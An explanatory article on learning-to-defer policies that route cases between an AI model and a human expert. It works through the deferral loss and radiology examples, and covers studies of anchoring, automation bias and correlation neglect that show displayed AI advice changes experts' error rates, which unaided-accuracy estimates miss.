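# Why deferral policies fitted on unaided expert accuracy fail once AI advice is displayed

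## How a deferral policy is fitted, and where its estimate of human error comes from

A deferral policy is a rule that decides, case by case, whether an AI model or a human expert makes the decision. For example, a hospital might let a model read most of its chest X-rays and send the rest to a radiologist. The branch of machine learning that fits such rules from data is called *learning to defer*. It grew out of the classifier with a reject option, which declines to answer when its confidence is too low, regardless of who handles the rejected case. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, trace the change to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, who argued in 2018 that the rule should also account for the human's chance of error. Handing over a case the model is unsure of doesn't help if the human is just as likely to get it wrong.

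A deferral policy needs an estimate of how often the expert errs on each kind of case. Developers usually take that estimate from answers that people gave on their own. In use, however, the expert often also sees the model's prediction or a notice that the model has passed the case on.

### The deferral loss and the best rule

Each case has features x (the image, say, or the transaction record) and a true label y. The model gives a prediction h(x). The expert gives an answer m, perhaps drawing on information that x leaves out, such as a conversation with the patient. The policy r(x) equals 1 when the case goes to the expert and 0 when the model decides. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the set-up the form that most later work uses. If every wrong decision costs 1 and asking the expert costs c(x), the deferral loss is

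L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · (1{m ≠ y} + c(x)) ]

Here 1{·} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases. For each case, only the part of the sum for whoever decides it counts. The penalty for asking, c, is measured in errors, so if c is 0.02, fifty consultations count as much as one mistake.

Finding the best rule takes little work, because r may take a different value at every x and the choices do not interfere with one another. At a given x, leaving the decision to the model costs P(h(x) ≠ y | x) on average, and asking the expert costs P(m ≠ y | x) + c(x). The best policy defers when

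P(m ≠ y | x) + c(x) ≤ P(h(x) ≠ y | x)

Mozannar and Sontag prove this for the case without an asking cost, where the best model to pair with the rule predicts the most probable label at each x. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) derives the same kind of comparison for a fixed, already trained classifier, with c as the margin by which the model's expected loss must exceed the expert's before the policy defers.

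The rule depends only on whether the expert is right, so it treats all wrong answers the same. The expert can outperform even the best possible classifier on x, because the expert may have information that x does not contain (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*).

In an example of the rule with invented figures, a radiology service has three kinds of film and incurs a penalty of 0.02 each time it asks the radiologist.

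| Kind of case | Share of cases | Model accuracy | Unaided expert accuracy | Expected loss, model decides | Expected loss, expert decides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear film | 60% | 97% | 95% | 0.03 | 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 | Model |
| Faint shadow | 25% | 80% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | Expert |
| Poorly exposed film | 15% | 85% | 86% | 0.15 | 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16 | Model |

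Team accuracy, the share of all cases decided correctly, whether by the model or the radiologist, is 93.45%. The model alone would reach 90.95% and the radiologist alone 92.4%. The policy leaves the poorly exposed films with the model even though the radiologist reads them slightly better. Sending them to the radiologist would raise team accuracy to 93.6%, but the extra consultations would cost twice what the extra accuracy is worth.

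Some of these decisions are closer than others. If the radiologist's error rate on poorly exposed films were 12% instead of 14%, the policy would send those films to the radiologist rather than the model. Films with faint shadows would go to the model only if the radiologist's error rate on them rose from 10% to above 18%.

### Learning the rule from data

Developers don't know the probabilities in the table, so they have to estimate them. The most direct way is to estimate the two error rates separately and compare them. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. They trained a diagnostic network and two small auxiliary networks, one to predict the doctors' error on a given photograph and one to predict the diagnostic network's error. They then ranked the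 photographs for automation by the difference between the two predictions. As a stand-in for the doctors' error, they trained the first auxiliary network to predict whether the doctors who had graded a photograph disagreed with one another. On their data, the doctors erred on about 5.5% of photographs and the algorithm on about 4%, while the best division of photographs between them reduced the error rate to roughly 3.5%.

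Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the policy together. Their network has one output score for each of the K possible labels and one more for the option "defer". A softmax function turns the K + 1 scores into positive shares that add up to 1. With p_y for the share of the true label and p_defer for the share of deferral, the training loss on one case is

−log p_y(x) − 1{m = y} · log p_defer(x)

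The left-hand term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier, and training on it raises the share of the true label. The right-hand term raises the share of deferral, but only on cases that the expert answered correctly. If a(x) is the expert's probability of being right at x, then at the minimum of the average loss, label i has the share P(y = i | x) / (1 + a(x)) and deferral has the share a(x) / (1 + a(x)). Because the denominators match, picking the largest share amounts to comparing the model's accuracy with the expert's, which is what the best rule requires. For a faint shadow whose two possible labels have probabilities 0.80 and 0.20, and an expert who is right 90% of the time, the shares are 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47, so the case goes to the expert. This version leaves out the cost of asking the expert. A more general loss in the same paper includes it by weighting each option by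 how much less it costs than the most costly one.

A separate training loss is necessary because the deferral loss changes in jumps, as decisions flip from right to wrong, and is computationally hard to minimise. A training loss is *consistent* if minimising it, with enough data and no restriction on the functions the network can represent, yields the best policy for the distribution the data came from. Mozannar and Sontag prove that their loss has this property. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the guarantee for a closely related loss for routing cases among several fixed experts. If the training loss is within ε of its minimum, the policy's expected cost is within 2√(C₀ε) of the best achievable, where C₀ is an upper limit on the cost of any one decision. With C₀ = 1, a training loss within 0.0001 of its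 minimum means the expected cost is at most 0.02 above the best achievable.

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, stress that consistency holds only when the search runs over all functions. They built synthetic data on which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule can together make no errors. Linear functions trained with the 2020 loss reached 89.1% accuracy on this data, and those trained with a replacement designed for such cases reached 97.9%. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) cites an older example by Long and Servedio from ordinary classification, in which a consistent loss restricted to linear functions leaves some error while an inconsistent one reduces it to zero.

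The other limit, which matters more here, is that the guarantee holds only for the distribution the data came from. The data are triples (x, y, m). If the experts who supplied m worked without seeing the model's output, the guarantee applies only to experts working that way. Collecting more triples of the same kind brings the policy closer to the best one for those experts, but does not show whether the policy suits experts who work under other conditions.

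*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) calls the joint approach single-stage and training a deferral rule on top of a fixed model two-stage. Which works better depends on the data. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, Mozannar and Sontag's joint method reached 70.12% accuracy, against 62.33% for separately trained confidence estimates. Mozannar and colleagues still recommend comparing separately trained estimates first, because this often works well.

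Joint training can produce a model that is poorly fitted to the cases the expert will handle. Leitão and colleagues conclude that joint training is unsuitable when the model also advises the expert, because the expert would then see the model's output on the cases where it is least reliable. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that their own loss may leave the classifier with high error on deferred cases, and they offer an extra term that makes it fit those cases too.

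### Whose answers the policy learns from

However developers fit the policy, the recorded answers m are its only information about the expert. In the data Raghu and colleagues used, each training photograph typically had one to three grades, each from a doctor who looked at it independently. A smaller evaluation set had many grades per photograph, plus a verdict that several doctors had reached by discussion, which served as the true label.

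Public benchmarks follow much the same pattern. Mozannar and colleagues assembled one with five real-world sources of human labels. For hate speech and chest X-rays, several people had annotated each item. Their consensus became the true label y, and one annotator's answer, drawn at random, became m. For two sets of everyday images and a set of predictions about criminal reoffending, m came from a separate round of annotation.

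The image set CIFAR-10H holds about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each of 10,000 small pictures. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert by drawing one of each picture's stored labels at random. This expert is right 95.22% of the time on average, but its accuracy varies from class to class, with 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses, and a deferral policy can exploit this variation. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) still builds its experts this way, from three groups of CIFAR-10H annotators. Showing a prediction cannot change labels that are already stored, so an experiment of this design cannot detect an effect of showing it.

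Other experts are entirely simulated, and a common design is an expert who answers perfectly on some classes and guesses on the rest. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested their method on nine synthetic fraud analysts because they lacked large datasets with several human answers per case. The method itself needs only one expert's answer per case, because it fits a single model of whether an expert will be right, with the expert's identity as an input.

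A working organisation would more naturally use its own records, but these have a different defect. Leitão and colleagues describe fraud teams that review perhaps 5% of purchases, those on which the model is least confident, so the human answers cover a small and unrepresentative part of the cases. The analysts also saw the model's score, so their answers do not measure unaided accuracy. In the research literature, though, unaided answers are the norm. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, noted that the people who labelled the test data for two earlier deferral systems knew neither the model's prediction nor whether it had deferred. One system was tested on historical human labels and the other on labels bought from crowdworkers.

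### One error rate for four displays

What the expert is shown on a deferred case is the *display*. Bondi and colleagues set out four possibilities, using photographs from wildlife cameras in which the task was to say whether an animal was present:

- nothing from the model, so that the expert sees only the photograph;
- a notice of deferral, such as "AI model deferred";
- the prediction, such as "AI model predicts no animal present";
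- the notice and the prediction together.

A prediction gives the expert a second opinion about the label. A notice of deferral doesn't include an opinion, but an expert who understands the policy can infer from it that the model is unreliable on that case. An expert shown both gets the model's opinion and a reason to doubt it.

In full generality, then, the expert has four error rates at each x, one for each display d:

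e_d(x) = P(m ≠ y | x, d)

The standard set-up has one human error rate for each x. Mozannar and colleagues model the human as a "fixed predictor", a function of whatever information the human has, and nothing in the formula lets that information change when the policy defers. Montreuil and colleagues write each expert in the standard problem as a function of x alone, and observe that standard learning to defer treats the information available to each expert as fixed. Mozannar and Sontag are a little more general, drawing m at random from a distribution that depends on x and y, but that distribution does not depend on the display either. In all three versions, P(m ≠ y | x) is the same whether the expert labelled the case for a dataset last year or has just received it from the model with a prediction attached. The set-up therefore uses the unaided error rate, e_d(x) with nothing on display,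 in place of the other three.

Some recent work relaxes the assumption of a fixed expert in other ways. Mou and colleagues let the expert's error rate change over time, citing a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their rule compares the model with the expert's performance at that hour, but has no term for the effect of displaying AI advice.

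Raghu and colleagues noted this gap as early as 2019. Doctors who see the algorithm's prediction may use it in their own answer, which would change the human error rate in the optimisation and be difficult to model in advance. For their main results, they sampled from the independent grades. Alves and colleagues mention that their model of expert correctness could take the AI's score as a further input if the experts see it. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines two human error rates, one with the supporting information withheld and one with it disclosed. In that paper's problem, however, the human always makes the decision and the policy controls only the disclosure.

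A deferral policy can use a single error rate for the expert if the expert sees no model output, or if seeing it doesn't change their answers. Bondi and colleagues tested whether it changes people's answers, and found that their accuracy on deferred photographs depended on what they were shown.

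## How experts change their answers when they see a prediction

An expert who sees a model's prediction may ignore it, shift a little towards it or switch to the opposite answer. Researchers have proposed several reasons why experts move too far towards the prediction or not far enough. The advised error rate, which is how often the expert errs on a kind of case when the advice is displayed, can therefore be higher or lower than the unaided rate.

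### Whether the advice moves a person, and how far

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, split the response into two stages. A person first decides whether to change the answer at all ("activation") and then, if so, how much to change it ("integration"). Write s₁ for the person's first answer, a for the advice and z for details such as age and sex. The final answer s₂ is

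s₂ = s₁, with probability 1 − π(s₁, a, z)

s₂ = k(s₁, a, z), with probability π(s₁, a, z)

Here π is the probability that the person changes their answer, and k is the answer they change to. Suppose someone gives the right label a probability of 60% and has a 50% chance of changing that to 80%. Their final answer averages 70%, but it is always either 60% or 80%.

To fit π and k, Vodrahalli and colleagues gave crowdworkers 32 two-option questions on one of four subjects. Participants marked an answer on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider, and could then adjust their answer. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of an earlier group of participants.

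| Task | Accuracy of the advice | Answers that moved | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 90.1% | 52.3% | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| City in a photograph | 87.5% | 55.7% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm in a Reddit comment | 78.1% | 34.7% | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Income from census data | 78.1% | 47.5% | 70.1% | 73.6% |

One small neural network estimates whether a person's answer will move, and a second estimates how far. Given one answer that moved and one that didn't, the first network assigns the higher probability to the one that moved more than 81% of the time, on participants outside the training data. The second explains 73% of the variation in how far people moved, with a typical error of 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. People were most likely to move when the advice was confident and wrong. Most first answers were right, so confident wrong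 advice usually contradicted the person. Becoming less sure also counted as moving, so these people did not necessarily switch to the wrong answer.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then used the fitted model to search for a better way to display the advice, and found that the display should overstate the advice's confidence. Among new participants in the UK, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher on the paintings and 1.7 points higher on the cities with the inflated confidence figures than with the honest ones, although the recommended labels were the same. The researchers don't recommend the method for practical use, partly because it can mislead people. Still, the result shows that people's error rate after seeing advice depends on the display as well as on the prediction. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, call this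 dependence "impressionability".

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, also found that people often leave their answers unchanged, with far more data. They showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each face belonged to someone over 21. Participants then saw a recommendation from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, the average move was 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. It was close to zero when the recommendation confirmed a firm view and largest when it contradicted one. On average, people stopped responding to "over 21" when they had put the probability above about 62%, and to "under 21" when they had put it below about 31%. Only 47% of participants individually met the researchers' test for such a threshold,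 so the averages combine people who respond quite differently.

In both experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice. An expert who opens a deferred case with the prediction already on screen has no first answer to keep, and may respond differently.

### Following the prediction too closely

*Anchoring* means staying too close to a value seen before forming one's own judgement. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) describes the classic demonstration. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, so it should not have affected their estimates. A model's prediction is usually informative, so experts are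 justified in moving their answers somewhat towards it. Anchoring on a prediction lowers the expert's error rate where the prediction is right and raises it where the prediction is wrong.

In 2022, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether people anchor on AI advice by varying how long they had to think. Crowdworkers saw a model's prediction and had between 10 and 25 seconds to predict whether each student would pass a class. Those given 25 seconds disagreed with deliberately wrong predictions more often, which is consistent with people needing time to adjust away from an anchor. Collins points out that the effect barely reaches statistical significance. The result also doesn't show whether people were adjusting from an anchor or accepting the prediction unless they saw a clear reason to reject it.

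*Automation bias* means following an automated suggestion when one's own information should have led to a different answer. It includes both acting on a wrong suggestion and missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

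The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies a 2023 mammography experiment as the clearest estimate of this effect among clinicians. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

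| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. When a suggestion was too high, inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow it, with an average bias score of 4.0 compared with 1.2 for the very experienced.

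The experimenters made up the suggestions, so these numbers don't describe any real AI product. The radiologists saw a suggestion on every case, so the numbers don't include an unaided error rate either. Part of the gap between the columns may come from correct suggestions raising accuracy.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the share that inexperienced readers rated "unremarkable" fell from 63.3% without the marks to 23.3% with them. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only thirty readings, so the protective effect of experience could easily be smaller than it looks. In a more recent experiment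 in Milan, reported by AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

### Looking less, or looking elsewhere

Advice can also change how hard an expert looks. If the model predicts with high confidence that nothing is wrong, the expert may search the image less thoroughly. This saves time, but the expert may miss a finding if the prediction is wrong.

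Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme. The readers examined 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, examined them again with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The researchers chose a set with many AI mistakes, including 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 healthy cases that it marked. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Their eyes also settled on fewer points per second (0.44, compared with 0.47 unaided).

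This drop of about 6% in the fixation rate seems too small to explain why sensitivity nearly halved. Readers may have looked in much the same places but judged what they saw differently. Wrong advice didn't always do harm. Readers correctly cleared more of the healthy cases that the tool marked, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' suggestion that readers may dismiss false alarms, but that would leave specificity unchanged rather than raise it. The AI-assisted round always came second, so a general shift towards recalling fewer women could explain part of both the fall in sensitivity and the rise in specificity.

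Other eye-tracking results suggest that AI marks redirect effort more than they reduce it. In a 2025 experiment by Gommers and colleagues, AI support drew radiologists' attention to suspicious areas and improved their accuracy (RSNA, *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*). *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) reports that these radiologists spent longer on lesions and covered less of the breast overall. Its own pilot on chest X-rays found that AI marks slowed reading. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, median reading time also rose, from 25 seconds with no visible marks to 34 seconds with four or more. The danger is probably greatest in areas the model leaves unmarked.

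These results do not show that AI support makes mammography worse on average. Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a week after *Radiology* published Taib and colleagues' results, it published a study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of specialists. A deferral policy depends on the balance between the wrong answers that advice corrects and the right answers that it spoils (the adoption rates u and v), and a test set with many AI errors mostly measures the spoiled ones.

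### Giving the prediction too little weight

Experts can also make the opposite mistake and trust their own judgement too much. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, cites a 1992 finding by Lee and Moray that people tend to follow automation when they trust it more than themselves. People who overrate themselves should then follow advice too rarely and make more errors than they would if they relied on it more. In the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, participants who saw the advice on the paintings were right 75.5% of the time, but would have been right 90.1% of the time if they had simply copied it, though overconfidence may not be the cause of the gap.

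The most detailed evidence on experts comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023). In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Each X-ray came with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, depending on the experimental condition. Some of the radiologists read each case both with and without the AI. The average verdict of five chest specialists served as the correct answer.

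The AI was CheXpert, a neural network from 2019, so the results describe how radiologists used a model of that generation. It was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve (the chance that it scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one) was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its output with the radiologists' readings would have reached 0.88.

When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their own estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their average accuracy didn't improve. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain. It also rose for radiologists who would have been unsure on their own and fell for those who would have been confident that the finding was absent. Reading took about 4% longer with the AI's probabilities displayed.

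To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how people combine two pieces of evidence. In simplified form it is

log(final odds) = b · log(weight of the AI's evidence) + d · log(odds from one's own reading)

Odds are the probability that the finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. A perfect reasoner who measures the AI's evidence correctly has b = d = 1. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias when b is larger than d and "automation neglect" when b is smaller. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88.

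These estimates imply that radiologists give the AI's evidence far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist is at even odds and the AI supplies independent evidence that should multiply the odds by nine. The radiologist should move to 90%, but with b = 0.26 moves only to about 64%. Overconfidence could be the cause, although the estimates don't establish this. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more from the AI, which would fit that explanation.

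The formula itself is questionable because it implies that people near 0% or 100% change their stated probability least. Kovach and colleagues saw the largest changes when the recommendation contradicted a view near one of those extremes. Two other rules, in which people move part of the way towards a belief that agrees with the recommendation, fitted their data better. Their participants were lay people who received a recommendation without a probability, so radiologists may still follow something closer to the formula. The values 0.26 and 0.88 are best taken as a summary of one experiment.

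### Counting the same evidence twice

Under-weighting the AI's advice can't explain why it made some answers worse. Someone whose only error is giving good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough, so whenever the advice changes their decision, the decision improves. Agarwal and colleagues traced the harm to another error, in how radiologists treated the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

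*Correlation neglect* means counting someone else's evidence as new when it overlaps with one's own. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so if a shadow on it has already made the radiologist suspicious, an AI score that reflects the same shadow adds little. A middling score such as 30% is high for an uncommon finding, so taken by itself it is evidence that the finding is present. It can mislead a radiologist who has already allowed for everything behind it. In the data, scores between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, when correct reasoning would have lowered them. Only the version of the formula with both under-weighting and correlation neglect reproduced that mistake.

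Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better. But the AI's effect varied widely among radiologists, and 48% of them improved with it.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when the harm from correlation neglect outweighs the benefit of the advice. In their model, a person estimates a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, and the loss is the squared error. The person and the AI each see some of the clues in a shared pool. Precision is one divided by the variance, so higher precision means better information. The person's starting knowledge has precision τ₀, the clues they have seen add τ_H, and the AI's clues have precision τ_A. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

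Someone who works alone has an expected loss of 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H). Someone who sees the AI's estimate and treats all of it as new has an expected loss of

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The left-hand term is the loss if the evidence really were all new, and the other is the penalty for overlap. Comparing this with the loss of working alone gives the conditions for help or harm. If less than half of the AI's clues overlap with the person's, the advice always helps. If more than half do, it helps only when

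τ_A > (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H)

A weak model therefore does harm when the expert already has most of its information. The greater this overlap, the stronger the model must be to help. The table shows the expected loss when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the overlap is 70%, where the threshold for helping is 0.8.

| Precision of the AI | Person alone | With advice, overlap ignored | With advice, weighed perfectly |
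|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.472 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |

In this example, the person who ignores the overlap outperforms both the AI alone and their own unaided work only when the AI's precision is between 0.8 and about 1.06. Above that range, the AI alone does better. If the overlap is more than 75%, the person doesn't outperform both at any level of AI precision.

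Amin and colleagues didn't fit their model to data, and a radiologist's yes-or-no decision won't follow its formulas exactly. The model also assumes that, apart from the double counting, the person gives the AI full weight. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave it much less, which probably softened the effect of double counting. The model does explain well how an accurate prediction can make a competent person worse, and why this depends on the kind of case, so designers of a deferral policy can't assume that advice shifts the expert's error rate by the same amount in every kind of case.

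### Whether following advice is a bias

Collins objects to calling any of this a bias before asking what a sensible person would have done. The crowdworkers in Rastogi and colleagues' experiments had heard that the model was 85% accurate, and the training examples were consistent with this. The experimenters then lowered its accuracy to about 60% without telling them. Workers who followed the model did worse than unaided workers on the cases it got wrong and better on the cases it got right. The only sure way to avoid the extra mistakes was to ignore the model completely. Every condition that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones.

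Collins thinks the more common problem is that people don't follow good advice enough. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies found that humans and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The estimate of b = 0.26 for radiologists also supports Collins's view.

The objection also applies to some of the expert evidence. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so it was reasonable to rely on the next one. A changed answer also need not mean that the expert deferred to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents who changed a mammogram's category gave a fairly even mix of reasons. Some said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, others trusted it more than their first judgement, and the rest gave another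 reason or an unclear one.

But the objection doesn't rule out automation bias. The definition requires that the person's own information should have led to a different answer, and the best check on that is an unaided reading of the same case, which Taib and colleagues had. Their median reader had caught 71% of the missed cancers without help, so in many cases the image contained enough to find the cancer. Still, a reader who knows that the tool is usually right may reasonably give a faint sign less weight, and the researchers had deliberately chosen cases on which the tool was often wrong.

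This dispute matters less for a deferral policy than it seems to, because the expert's error rate changes even if the expert uses the advice perfectly. The *value of information* is the fall in the expert's expected error caused by showing the advice. In Amin and colleagues' model, it is always positive for a perfect reasoner if the advice contains anything new, as the right-hand column of the table above shows, but it can be negative for someone who misuses the advice. The unaided error rate is accurate only if the value of information is zero.

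The same is true of yes-or-no decisions. On the poorly exposed films from the invented radiology service, the radiologist is right 86% of the time and the model 85%. Suppose the radiologist feels sure about half of these films and is right on 94% of them, but is right on only 78% of the rest. The model is right on 85% of each half. A radiologist who weighs the advice perfectly will keep their own answer when sure and take the model's when unsure. This raises their accuracy to 89.5%, cutting their error rate from 14% to 10.5%. A policy fitted on unaided answers still uses 14% and leaves these films to the model, although the advised radiologist would now be the better choice even after the 0.02 penalty for asking.

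## How changed answers make the error estimates and the routing wrong

The radiologist in that example improved because they followed the model only when they were unsure. A radiologist who followed it at the wrong times would have got worse, and no one could have predicted this from their unaided answers. The rates at which an expert adopts correct and incorrect advice determine whether the changed answers only make the accuracy estimate wrong or also send cases to the wrong decider.

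### Corrected and spoiled answers

Cases of one kind fall into four groups, depending on whether the model is right and whether the expert would be right unaided. Let G be the share that both get right, A the share that only the model gets right, and B the share that only the expert gets right. Both are wrong on the rest. The model's accuracy is G + A, the expert's unaided accuracy is G + B, and the expert's advantage over the model is B − A.

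Now show the expert the prediction, and suppose that the only thing that changes is whether they adopt it. Where both are right, the advice confirms the expert's answer. Where both are wrong, the expert can at most swap one wrong answer for another. Accuracy therefore changes only through A, where the expert switches to the right answer in a share u of cases, and through B, where they switch to the wrong answer in a share v:

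advised accuracy = unaided accuracy + uA − vB

Subtracting the model's accuracy gives the advised expert's advantage:

advised accuracy − model accuracy = (1 − v)B − (1 − u)A

An expert who adopts the model's advice does exactly as well as the model on that case, so the comparison depends only on cases where the expert overrules the model, rightly in (1 − v)B and wrongly in (1 − u)A. If there is no penalty for asking the expert, the best policy defers when (1 − v)B exceeds (1 − u)A. A policy fitted on unaided answers compares B with A instead.

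Assuming that experts change their answers only by adopting the AI's is a simplification. Advice can also make an expert search less thoroughly, and a disagreement can prompt the expert to look again and find an answer that neither had given. Either effect would add terms to the formula.

Researchers who ask people for an answer before and after advice can measure u and v directly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures "relative AI-reliance", which corresponds to u, and "relative self-reliance", which corresponds to 1 − v. When a person's first answer already matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the advice.

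How often people follow advice overall is much less informative. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) consider yes-or-no decisions where a model is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its recommendations. The person's accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow.

### When only the forecast is wrong

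For deferred cases, the forecast of the expert's accuracy is off by uA − vB, which can be zero even when the expert changes many answers. Montreuil and colleagues similarly split an error rate by whether a reference expert without advice is right or wrong. In their numerical example, the reference expert is wrong on 20% of cases, and the error rate to be estimated is 10% where the reference is right and 60% where it is wrong. If the reference rate is a person's error rate without advice and the estimated rate is the same person's with advice, the advice corrects the answer in 8% of all cases and makes it wrong in another 8%. The error rate with advice is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%, the same as without it.

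The routing may still be right when uA − vB isn't zero. With a cost c of asking, the fitted policy defers when B − A − c is positive, and the advice shifts this margin by uA − vB. The policy picks the wrong decider only if the shift moves the margin across zero. The resulting loss is how far past zero the margin ends up, so it is smaller than the error in the forecast unless the margin was zero to begin with. For example, if the expert has a ten-point advantage on a kind of case and the advice lowers the expert's accuracy by five points, the forecast will be five points too high, but the expert will still be the right choice.

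The simplest case to work out is an expert who is equally likely to adopt right and wrong advice when it contradicts them, so that u = v = s. The formulas become

advised accuracy = (1 − s) · unaided accuracy + s · model accuracy

advised accuracy − model accuracy = (1 − s)(B − A)

Seeing the model's advice moves the expert's accuracy a share s of the way towards the model's. The gap between them shrinks, but whichever was more accurate remains so. If there is no penalty for asking the expert, the policy therefore still picks the right decider, and only its error estimate is wrong.

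Asking usually does cost something. The expert is worth asking only if (1 − s)(B − A) is at least c, which means that the unaided advantage has to be at least

c / (1 − s)

The fitted policy requires an advantage of only c, so it wrongly defers every kind of case where the unaided advantage lies between the two thresholds. With the hypothetical radiology service's penalty of 0.02, the required advantage grows as follows.

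| Share of contradicting advice that the expert adopts (s) | Unaided advantage needed to justify asking |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 points |
| 25% | 2.7 points |
| 50% | 4 points |
| 75% | 8 points |
| 90% | 20 points |

The service defers only the films with faint shadows, on which the radiologist is right 90% of the time and the model 80%. If the radiologist adopts half of the advice that contradicts them, their accuracy falls to 85%, and team accuracy is 92.2% instead of the forecast 93.45%. The routing stays correct until s exceeds 80%.

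The range of wrongly deferred cases grows in proportion to c. Gao and colleagues point out that the cost of consulting a specialist can change after training, depending on workload and urgency. If c doubles to 0.04 and s is 50%, the required advantage rises from 4 points to 8, but a policy that only updates the cost will require 4.

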